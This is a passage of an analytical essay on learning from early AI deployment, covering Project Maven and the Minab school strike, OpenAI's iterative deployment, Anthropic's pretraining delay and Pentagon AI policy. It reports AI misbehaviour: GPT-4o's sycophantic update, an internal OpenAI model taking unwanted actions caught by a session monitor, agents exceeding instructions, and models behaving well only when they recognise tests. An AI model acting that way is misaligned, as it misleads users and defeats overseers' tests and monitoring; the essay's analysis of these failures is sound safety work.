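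In 2019 an analyst noticed the change but recorded it in a digital tool not linked to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, says people reviewed the building several times without anyone updating its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years late, and Congress's auditors flagged long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

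Several later checks might have caught the mistake. Commanders can ask for target vetting, an optional review of the intelligence behind a target. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used this procedure. Shanahan, now retired, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. CNN's sources, cited by The New Arab, said the military had bypassed warnings to recheck old intelligence before using it. The reviewers also had more locations to check, because officials had reportedly added hundreds to the lists of potential targets in the weeks before the war, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*.

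Staff cuts may have made this worse. A former Pentagon official told TribLive that the military's no-strike list was known to be out of date, and that work to update it stopped after Hegseth cut the office responsible. CENTCOM's spokesman denied reports that the command had only one person left on this work, but gave no other number.

### What reporters say about AI's part

In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they blamed on ordinary human failings. Former officers and people familiar with the campaign gave a similar account in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). They said the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, while the Minab compound would have been on a list that people had compiled over decades.

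Later reports described a larger role for AI. In September Bloomberg cited officials involved in the Pentagon's review who blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and an over-reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, repeats this list, but its headline names only AI as a cause. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026).

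These accounts could all be right. If the database listed the school as a naval building, Maven could have recommended it for the same reason a human planner would have. The software would then have worked as designed, as former officials told O'Connor such systems largely did. People would have relied on it too much by assuming that a recommendation meant someone had checked the record.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). The role of Claude, a language model that reportedly ran inside Maven at the time, is even less clear. The Decoder says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Officials told The New York Times that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Dario Amodei, chief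 executive of Claude's developer, Anthropic, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

Attributing the strike to an old record does not settle who was responsible. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued in March that the strike was not a blameless mistake, because the military had not taken all feasible precautions. A United Nations mission later cited grounds to believe it was a war crime, according to EconoTimes.

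### The unpublished inquiry

One of CNN's sources said that officials knew within days how the mistake had happened. The investigators gave CENTCOM their findings in April, according to CNN's report in Egypt Independent. An official said the delay since then was because the failures went back years and needed more study. But as of early July the Pentagon had not requested a review from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees the target database.

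On 19 May CENTCOM's commander said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In July members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that the report had been nearly finished for months, but Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold it until at least after the midterm elections on 3 November. The Pentagon had still not released it on 26 November.

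CENTCOM may have learned from the fault and changed its procedures without announcing it. But other commands and allies now use Maven too, and outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has fixed the fault.

### What nine years of use could reveal

Early use exposed the faults that soldiers could see. They noticed when the software mistook a bush for a person, when weather caused errors, and when a screen was awkward to use. Developers were on hand and wanted to keep their contracts, so they fixed these faults quickly. For faults of this kind, Maven is one of the best examples of early deployment working as its advocates say it does.

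The fault behind Minab was different. The image of the building might have been clear and the coordinates exact, and only the description wrong. Practice targets on an Army range would not reveal that kind of error, because everybody knows what they are. Most of the targets in Ukraine probably wouldn't reveal it either, if they were Russian forces that a sensor had recently spotted. The corps could have sent the Ukrainians thousands more points of interest without learning how many old records of buildings in Iran were wrong.

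Even where the records were of the same kind, a small number of strikes could easily have failed to expose the problem. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one in every 1,000 records still describes a site as military after civilians have taken it over.

| Targets struck | Expected number of such sites | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 70 (a busy day in Ukraine) | 0.07 | 7% |
| 267 (the busiest day in Ukraine) | 0.27 | 23% |
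| 1,000 (the first day in Iran) | 1 | 63% |
| 13,000 (the first month in Iran) | 13 | Almost 100% |

The error rate is the same in every row. A commander using the system at the scale of Ukraine could go days without a mistake and reasonably conclude that the records were sound. At the scale of Iran, the same records would produce a mistake on most days like the first day of the war.

Earlier use also hadn't shown how people would review targets at that pace. In Ukraine the Americans had never handled more than 267 in a day, and someone else decided whether to fire. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to confirm that a target is legitimate, so mistakes are bound to happen. A rehearsal with 1,000 realistic files a day, some deliberately out of date, might have shown how many of the outdated files reviewers would catch.

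Others had already found the problem of stale records, though. In Syria in the mid-2010s, American target data was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. Together with the auditors' warning and the analyst's note, this gave the military more notice of the problem than it had of most faults in Maven itself. But bad records did not make Maven slower or harder to use, and the people they endangered were not its users. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians, and therefore don't get them. He also warned that an AI tool modeled on existing work practices can speed up people's mistakes, and that nobody learns from these mistakes unless someone checks the results of each strike.

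By 2026 Maven was also much harder to abandon. In 2018 a unit could unplug it. When Google declined to renew its contract after employee protests, the programme continued without the company. Probasco wrote in 2024 that the Scarlet Dragon version still had no guaranteed long-term funding. *A Strike That Changed the Debate*, from Developments Today, reports that after the Minab strike the Pentagon made Maven a programme of record, an established programme with its own place in the budget. Kraus finds it hard to imagine the Pentagon turning back.

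### The case for having started early

The best defence of Maven's early start compares it with rushed adoption. If the Pentagon had ignored AI until the end of 2025 and then bought a targeting system for the war, it would have had better models than the 2017 team, because AI was improving anyway. But it would have had no working links to satellite data, no engineers who had spent years beside soldiers, and few operators who knew when to switch an algorithm off. Commanders in a hurry might still have asked for 1,000 targets a day. The system would probably have made the same mistakes that Maven made in Somalia, but they would have led to missile strikes, and it would have used the same old database. By this comparison, starting early very likely prevented some deaths, though not those at Minab.

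Some of Maven's supporters say it should have spread faster. In August 2021, during the withdrawal from Kabul, an American drone strike that did not use Maven killed ten civilians. One member of the Maven team blamed their deaths on delays in putting AI on military drones. Nobody can test that claim now, but it is plausible that software could sometimes spot civilians whom people miss. It might also have helped at Minab. Some targeting experts want an automatic check of each target against public services such as Google Maps, with anything odd sent to a person for review.

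The defence is weaker if the alternative was a slower war. Without Maven, American commanders would have needed far more people to strike 1,000 targets in a day, and might have struck fewer. The naval compound could still have been hit, since it had been in the database for more than ten years. Reviewers would have had more time for each target, but they had already looked at this building several times in calmer years and left the record unchanged.

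Someone could have found the mistake without a war or nine years of practice. The school had its own website, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. If an analyst needed ten minutes to look up what now stands at each site, checking 1,000 targets would take 167 hours, about a week's work for four people.

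## AI developers that release models in order to learn from them

OpenAI learns from the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT, whereas Project Maven's developers learned from soldiers at a few dozen sites. OpenAI cites this learning as a safety reason for releasing its models. Under a policy it calls iterative deployment, it releases successive AI models in stages and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safer. A missile or a welfare scheme stays much the same while its use grows, but a more capable model soon replaces each AI model. Finding a fault in one model therefore helps most if the next model is likely to have a similar fault.

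### From low stakes to continuous progress

OpenAI explained its reasoning in a 2023 statement about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. It wanted to release weaker systems first so that the world would not have just "one shot to get it right". It thought it needed experience of running its models in the real world because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. It also expected early releases to give people and governments time to see what AI does, pass laws and decide what they wanted "while the stakes are relatively low".

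OpenAI can learn from a release much faster than society can. It can change a model within days of noticing a fault, but a legislature that learns from ChatGPT that some jobs are at risk may need years to respond. By then, people will be using much more capable models.

OpenAI also said in 2023 that the harms of releasing models might one day outweigh the benefits, and that it would then significantly change its plans. It did not say how it would recognise that point.

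OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) gives another reason for releasing models to learn from them. The company once expected AGI to arrive in a single leap from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. On that view, it could prepare only by treating weak models with more caution than they seemed to need. It now expects AGI to be one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, which would let it make the next system safe by learning from the current one. This reasoning assumes that if each model differs only a little from the last, its faults should be similar too.

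OpenAI calls the lessons from releasing earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and says some future models may be too risky for general release. It might give those models only to trusted users, or keep them private and release only tools they have made.

In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, says that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time. He doubts that OpenAI's steps between models are small enough, saying that some of its new systems could be very different from its earlier ones.

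### GPT-2 and the burden of proof

In its 2025 account, OpenAI uses GPT-2, a language model from February 2019, as its example of the old, more cautious approach. GPT-2 could write a few coherent paragraphs before drifting into nonsense. OpenAI worried that people would misuse the model, so the company held back the full version and let a few news outlets try a demonstration. It later released a partial version, and the full model some months later. Many academic researchers thought the fears were overblown, and some people suspected a publicity stunt.

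Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, helped plan the GPT-2 release and objected to the company's new account of it. He wrote that the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment because OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. He said that none of the caution had depended on expecting AGI to arrive in a leap.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar point in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025). Critics in 2019 wanted OpenAI to publish the whole model at once for anyone to download. A company cannot recall a model that people have copied onto their own computers, so the staged release let OpenAI find out whether misuse would be a problem while it could still switch the model off. In the economic models, too, it is better to begin with partial use when a technology is hard to withdraw.

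Little of the feared misuse occurred, but that does not show that the caution was a mistake. If a model has a 5 percent chance of enabling serious misuse, a few months' delay will look unnecessary afterwards 19 times out of 20, but it may still have been justified because little is lost by waiting that long.

Brundage was more concerned about future models. He thought OpenAI was shifting the burden of proof, so that people with safety concerns would need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before the company would act. This would be a serious flaw in a policy of learning from release, because a company that gets most of its evidence of harm by releasing models, and won't hold a model back without such evidence, will release nearly everything. OpenAI can reply that it tests its models before release and has a written framework for deciding which risks are too high. But it still has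 to decide what to do when the evidence is mixed, and it faced such a decision seven weeks after Nolan reported Brundage's criticism.

### The update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's specification for its models had a section against sycophancy.

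OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the fault reached users. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems. The update did well on the standard tests. In an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with other users', the people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company relied on the favourable test results and released the update.

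The A/B test was a poor way to detect this fault because people often enjoy flattery, so more flattery improved the results. A larger trial would probably have produced the same misleading result with greater statistical confidence. Robodebt had a similar flaw. The department counted false debts as savings, so its reported savings grew as it raised more false debts.

OpenAI thinks the cause was a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Like the torpedo's designers, OpenAI had trouble seeing how one part affected another, although in the torpedo one fault hid the next.

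Once the update was in general use, OpenAI staff watched early usage and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April they could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. They could do this because ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI controls.

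OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let behavioural problems block a release even when the metrics looked good. It also planned to try some updates on volunteers first. It had also learned that more users than it had realised were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

However, the stakes were not clearly low. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. If the update led only one user in a million to do something dangerous, that could be up to 500 people. OpenAI could also have avoided the episode by listening to its testers, so it is a better example of fast correction than of a fault that only wide release could reveal.

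### An internal model paused and restored

OpenAI found a later problem through a much smaller deployment. In 2026 it had a model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited, monitored use inside the company revealed unwanted actions that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model.

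OpenAI then turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to keep following its instructions during long tasks. It also built a monitor that reviews a whole session, because steps that each look harmless can add up to something unacceptable. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user. To check these safeguards, the company reran a small set of the situations where the model had gone wrong. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

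This episode fits the argument for early deployment better than the GPT-4o update does. Few people were using the model, and OpenAI was monitoring it for problems and could withdraw access immediately. But the users were the company's own staff, so the episode supports a period of limited internal use before release and provides little evidence about the value of releasing a model to the public.

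The evidence also comes entirely from OpenAI, which did not say how many unwanted actions it had seen or how many the new safeguards caught. Rerunning old situations shows whether the same problems recur, but is less informative about new situations.

Mowshowitz thinks iterative deployment is a good policy only if a company also uses it to decide when to stop. OpenAI did stop several times in 2026. It paused some training in August, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). In September it disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, and paused training of its most advanced models. It then delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The delay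 counts against Brundage's fear that the company would keep releasing models until someone proved an imminent danger. But OpenAI made the decision under growing public pressure, a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

### When trial and error fails

Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, accept that companies learn from their mistakes but doubt that this will prevent a catastrophe. Companies already have commercial reasons to fix faults that annoy their customers, so if all of AI's dangerous faults are of that kind, ordinary business will probably deal with them. These researchers think safety work should concentrate on faults that trial and error cannot fix, because the remaining danger comes from those.

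Trial and error fails if nobody sees the problem. When developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers, the ratings can improve even if the answers don't. The training removes faults that raters notice, but it can strengthen faults that they overlook or mistake for good qualities, as training on thumbs-up ratings probably did with GPT-4o. Other harms take too long to appear. A short laboratory trial of leaded petrol, for example, would not have shown what decades of exposure did to people.

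Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has 100 faults, of which 90 are visible in use and 10 are not, and that each release lets the developer fix half of the remaining visible faults. After five releases, fewer than three visible faults are left, a fall of 97 percent. All 10 hidden faults are still there, and they now make up more than three quarters of the total. Because the developer sees only the visible faults, it would be most confident when most of the remaining faults were hidden.

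Trial and error also fails if the first serious failure is irreversible. This could happen if a new model is suddenly much more capable than the last, but it could also happen if progress is gradual. A developer whose models improve slowly gets more attempts before one can do irreparable harm, but the number is still limited, and the problem changes between attempts because each model is different.

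Other researchers reply that people can learn a great deal before then. Developers do have to succeed on the first critical try, meaning the first time a failure would be irreversible, but they can learn from failures in weaker models. They can also deliberately build faults into laboratory models and practise finding them. There may also be no single decisive moment. Training on people's ratings fixes some problems while hiding others, so it is more useful to ask how much trial and error helps than whether it works at all.

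This reply seems right about what people can learn, but they may not act on what they learn. A company can build a stronger model before it understands a weaker one's failures. The early failure at Davis-Besse did little harm and engineers diagnosed it correctly, but the accident at Three Mile Island still happened 18 months later.

### Models that recognise tests

AI models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, a problem that did not arise with torpedoes or reactors. A model might behave well in a test but differently in real work, which would make laboratory tests less informative and give developers more reason to monitor how their models behave in use.

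A model's ability to recognise tests also weakens the evidence from good behaviour. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a dangerous tendency. A model with this tendency would misbehave in one task in 200, but never in a task it recognises as a test. The developer runs 1,000 tests and sees no misbehaviour.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Chance of the tendency after 1,000 clean tests |
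|---|---|
| None | Less than 0.1% |
| Half | 0.9% |
| 90% | 6.3% |
| All | 10% |

If a model recognises every test, good test results don't show how it will behave in real use. Deployment helps because the model is less likely to mistake real use for a test. But a model that can recognise tests may also be able to tell a trivial task from an important one. If it behaves well only when little is at stake, years of good conduct in low-stakes work will not show how it would behave with more power. Careful monitoring would not fix this, because early deployment would lack the high stakes that change the model's behaviour.

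### Anthropic's delay

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow the growth of their models' abilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up (Amodei, 2026). In November Anthropic chose to spend more time preparing before it built its next model, and Amodei announced in a second essay that it had delayed the model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January.

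Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to safety-related work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

This delay is a form of learning by waiting, but its value depends on the research that people do in that time. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each year without a disaster is reassuring, whereas six weeks without one before a model is trained reveal almost nothing about that model. A hundred people working for those six weeks would do about eleven and a half person-years of research. Waiting suits the problem of theft particularly well, since nobody can take back stolen weights and a company should not have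 to lose a model to learn how to guard it. It suits faults like those in OpenAI's internal model less well, because those came to light only in use. Anthropic kept its existing models on sale during the delay, so it could still learn from how people used them.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model to estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay would make dangerous capabilities arrive a median of only two to three days later (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect can be this small because Anthropic continued its other research and can use the findings in the later model.

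Amodei, by contrast, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He and Lifland are measuring different things. A six-week pause could erase much of Anthropic's lead over a competitor while hardly changing when the industry as a whole reaches a dangerous level of ability. One commenter on that post asked whether outsiders could tell a real pause from a normal gap between training runs.

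Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it to help develop more capable ones. Lifland estimates that continuing this throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same forecasting model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that researchers would lose little during each wait because they could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

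In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Lifland welcomes the wait, partly as practice for longer ones, but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete stop as neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

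## Adopting AI early in government: the proposal and US policy in 2026

In an April 2025 essay for Forethought, Lizka Vaintrob urged the US federal government to adopt AI steadily so that it would not have to rush later. In January 2026, the Pentagon ordered its staff to adopt AI as fast as they could. Both wanted the government to use more AI soon, but they had very different ideas about how much checking should go with it.

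### Why a slow start could end in a rush

Vaintrob thought the government was falling behind private companies. Private-sector job listings were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and public-sector professionals reported using AI less than most Americans did. She expected the gap to grow because of long-standing problems, including a shortage of technical staff, outdated computers, slow purchasing rules and little reward for officials who try something new. The Department of Defense was the exception, accounting for 70 to 90 percent of federal AI contracts.

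She worried that pressure to automate would build until a crisis released it. Hackers might break into government systems and embarrass the administration, or a terrorist attack might succeed because an agency had been too slow. Officials would then install AI in a hurry and skimp on testing and security.

Vaintrob expects such a rush to be more dangerous the later it comes. AI systems will be more capable and autonomous, so a bad one could do more damage. There may be fewer leading developers, which would weaken the government's bargaining position. Agencies with little experience of AI would have few people able to judge what they were buying. An agency that starts now can try one system at a time, train its staff, and use some of the time it saves to manage the next system.

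She also gave reasons for early adoption that do not depend on a crisis. The government may need AI to keep up with the problems AI causes, for example by checking whether developers are obeying safety rules. If most agencies fall behind, the few that use AI well, or the companies that supply it, could gain power at the others' expense.

### Her safeguards and the risks she concedes

Vaintrob wanted the government to speed up AI adoption selectively. She recommended simpler purchasing rules and more technical staff, and wanted agencies to separate low-risk uses from high-risk ones and let employees experiment with the low-risk ones. For high-stakes work, she wanted the government to build its own capacity to test AI and later make such tests compulsory. Agencies would also need backup systems, staff who could take over if the AI failed, clear limits on where they could use it, and secure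 ways for employees to report breaches.

Officials are most likely to drop a burdensome safeguard in a crisis, when they most need it, so she preferred a few strong safeguards that are easy to follow, and automatic ones where possible. In case the government still adopts AI in a rush, she suggested that people outside it prepare emergency teams of AI experts and test products in advance.

She conceded that early adoption has serious risks. People who control a government's AI could use it to reach sensitive data or to subvert democratic decisions. Automated military systems might escalate a conflict, and other countries might respond by speeding up their own adoption. Steady adoption could also make officials less alert to danger, or make them want more automation than they can safely manage, in which case a gradual start could lead to a rush as well.

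### Would a government restrict what it depends on?

One critic of the essay thought Vaintrob had underrated a different danger, that a government that depends on AI will be reluctant to restrict it because restrictions would disrupt its own work. If Microsoft Office turned out to be dangerous, he argued, officials would be slower to ban it because they use it every day. Light-water reactors raised the same worry about lock-in, but with AI the government is both customer and regulator.

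Vaintrob replied that she shared the worry but thought the alternative was worse. She expected that if the government didn't use AI, its attempts to regulate the technology would be ineffective, or companies would end up regulating themselves. She also thought companies would have more undue influence over a government that had no expertise of its own or relied on a single supplier. Another participant doubted that dependence was a major problem. He said that the government relies heavily on software without doing much to promote it, and that a government that uses a product probably understands its drawbacks better.

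The critic also said that the government lacks the will to regulate AI more than it lacks the competence. Vaintrob answered that it needs both. He also pointed out that she had offered no evidence that gradual adoption is safer than rapid adoption. She said she was fairly confident that it is, but did not argue the point further. The cases in earlier sections, particularly the air mail crashes of 1934, give her some support, but they also include gradual adoptions that taught people very little.

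Vaintrob's case depends partly on how likely a crisis is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rushed adoption in a crisis would do 100 units of harm. Early adoption does 10 units of harm for certain, but reduces the harm in a crisis to 30 because staff already know the technology. Early adoption is then better if the chance of a crisis is above about 14 percent. Now suppose early adoption also makes the government 10 percentage points less likely to pass a restriction that would prevent another 100 units of harm. This adds 10 units of expected harm, so the chance of a crisis has to be above about 29 percent. Vaintrob and her critic did not give figures, but they seem to disagree mostly about how much harm early adoption would do by making restrictions less likely.

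### The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, adopted its AI strategy on 9 January in a six-page memorandum from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Hegseth ordered the department to become an "AI-first" force and started seven leading projects, including AI agents to help commanders plan and fight battles, and GenAI.mil, a website that gives staff access to commercial AI models. Each project's users were to give a first demonstration within six months.

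Parts of the memorandum resemble the case for early deployment. Hegseth wrote that in these projects "failure accelerates learning and improvement". He wanted troops to try AI in the field and developers to get their feedback within days. He also required modular designs so that the department could replace one company's component with another's. This should make it easier to drop a bad product.

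Other parts concern only speed. Hegseth wanted the department to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. Project Maven's developers had worked in 90-day cycles. The department would base continued funding for AI projects mainly on how much people used them and how much they helped the mission. Neither measure would necessarily reveal a fault that harms someone other than the user.

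Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment. If he meant it as AI researchers do, he was telling the department to accept AI that sometimes does not do what people intend. But officials also use the word to mean agreement between offices, so he may have meant only that nobody should wait for every office to agree.

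His remarks on testing are ambiguous too. He told the department to eliminate "blockers" to data sharing, hiring, and test and evaluation, among other things. This could mean removing whatever delays testing, or treating testing itself as a delay. The second reading better fits the end of his list, "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". He set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not written into law. Three days later he told an audience at SpaceX that the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks", according to Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, predicts that the board will leave less time for testing.

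### The department's case for speed

Hegseth's main argument is that the United States is in a race. Commercial AI is improving so quickly that a year-old model is much worse than a current one, and troops who use the old one may face an enemy with a newer one. In November 2025 he had applied the same reasoning to weapons in general: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk" (Defense News, *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, 2026). In other words, he would accept more bad purchases so that troops were less likely to fight with outdated equipment.

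He has a point about the harm of delay. Gene Dodaro, then head of Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), called the department "alarmingly slow" at delivering new weapons, according to Defense Daily's *GAO*. Wildavsky had made a similar argument about nuclear power.

AI also saves the department routine work. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, said it could draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200, according to Fortune (2026). Congress required about 1,400 such reports in 2020. If AI saved as much time on each, it would free about 150 people for a year. This looks like a good low-stakes use, since staff can check a draft before they send it, but Congress relies on these reports to oversee the department, so an unnoticed mistake in one may hide a fault elsewhere.

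The argument for accepting acquisition risk depends on troops finding the faults before they have to fight. The war with Iran began seven weeks after Hegseth signed the memorandum.

### Fewer people to check the weapons

Hegseth had begun cutting the Pentagon's main testing office before he wrote the AI strategy. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees trials of new weapons and reports to Congress on how they perform. This office criticised the Army's training of Patriot crews. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. He said some of its work was redundant and not required by law, and that the cut would save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

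GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, examined the results. By January 2026 the office was back up to 45 posts. The number of weapons programmes it oversaw had fallen from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, but the number per civilian post had still risen from about two to nearly four. Staff told the auditors that they were overseeing weapons they did not know enough about, and that troops were more likely to receive equipment with undocumented faults.

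The Pentagon's testing office has least control over the weapons that the services are developing fastest. A quicker route for new weapons, the "middle tier of acquisition", skips some of the usual steps, and its programmes fall outside the office's formal mandate. In February 2026 only 15 of the roughly 110 active programmes on this route were on the office's list, according to Defense News. The office's staff feared that the services would use the route to avoid tests the law would otherwise require. The reorganisation also abolished the section that dealt with emerging technologies.

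GAO did not find a weapon that had reached troops with a fault the office had missed. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing, and the reorganisation streamlined some of the office's procedures. GAO's evidence covers weapons of every kind, so it does not show how many AI systems now go without independent tests. But a missed fault can take years to appear, and with fewer testers looking, a short list of known faults is weaker evidence than it used to be that there are few faults.

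Other ways to save time include bringing in testers when the department first plans a programme, testing in repeated rounds, and getting continual comments from users, all of which GAO has recommended. These steps would address Hawley's complaint that soldiers got to try Patriot too late.

### Three people in an office of ten

The Pentagon has a separate programme, Responsible AI, for making its AI safe and trustworthy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026) explained that one of the programme's aims is to speed up adoption, because people are quicker to use a system they trust. Vaintrob made a similar argument for clear safety rules.

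The programme's central office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). Officials did not expect to fill the rest while they were reorganising. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by then, and officials thought the true number was higher. Each military service is responsible for checking its own AI systems, but the central office is supposed to give the services guidance and help them learn from one another.

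The services had wanted more of that help than they were getting. A council where they discuss these problems did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Officials in four parts of the department said that during the gap they had run into difficulties the council could have helped with. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still unfinished.

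GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI system each. Seven said they would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment, and three did not know. Four of the ten had not identified any operational risks. Ten systems are too few to represent the whole department, and GAO did not choose them for that purpose. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the Air Force said it had too little information about the data and algorithms behind companies' proprietary models. Extra staff might not solve this problem, and without that information the Air Force may notice a failure but be unable to trace its cause.

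Most of these weaknesses predate the January strategy. The council stopped meeting before Hegseth took office, and GAO's survey ended in August 2025. But Hegseth ordered faster adoption when the office was already short-staffed. The same undersecretary now oversees both the Responsible AI staff and the board that removes barriers to AI, so he has to both promote AI and check it, much as the Atomic Energy Commission did with nuclear power.

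The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to fix the council and the staffing, but GAO still listed both as open in late October.

### Civilian agencies

Vaintrob was more concerned about civilian agencies, which were adopting AI more slowly than the military. Civilian agencies reported 710 uses of AI in 2023 and more than 3,600 in 2025, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). The number of agencies reporting any rose from 21 to 41. Some of the increase is probably due to clearer reporting instructions. Nearly 60 percent of the uses whose stage is known were at the pilot stage or earlier, and 13 large agencies accounted for about three-quarters of all reported uses.

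So far this resembles the gradual adoption that Vaintrob wanted, but agencies are weak on the safeguards. They have to give details of testing, monitoring and appeals for "high-impact" uses, such as some in law enforcement and health care. Agencies left out some of this information for more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses in operation in 2025. An agency may have run the tests without reporting them, but the public can't tell. These gaps matter because they can hide failures, as when Robodebt's officials kept a bad pilot result from almost everyone for years.

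The government has also narrowed the definition of a high-risk use. Under President Biden it covered AI that controlled or significantly influenced an outcome, but now, under President Trump, the AI has to be the "principal basis" for the outcome. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found 32 that had lost their high-risk label, including nine in law enforcement at the Department of Justice. The new definition could leave out a system that only makes recommendations, even if a hurried official accepts nearly all of them.

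Agencies are not building much expertise of their own either. Since the start of 2025, they have posted only 160 listings for full-time jobs that explicitly require AI skills, compared with 318 in 2024 alone. Contractors had a part in 72 percent of the fully operational AI uses for which agencies gave details of who developed them. Vaintrob had worried that the government's AI capacity might lie almost entirely with contractors. If a contractor's staff learn from early failures and then leave for another client, the agency may have to learn the same lessons again.

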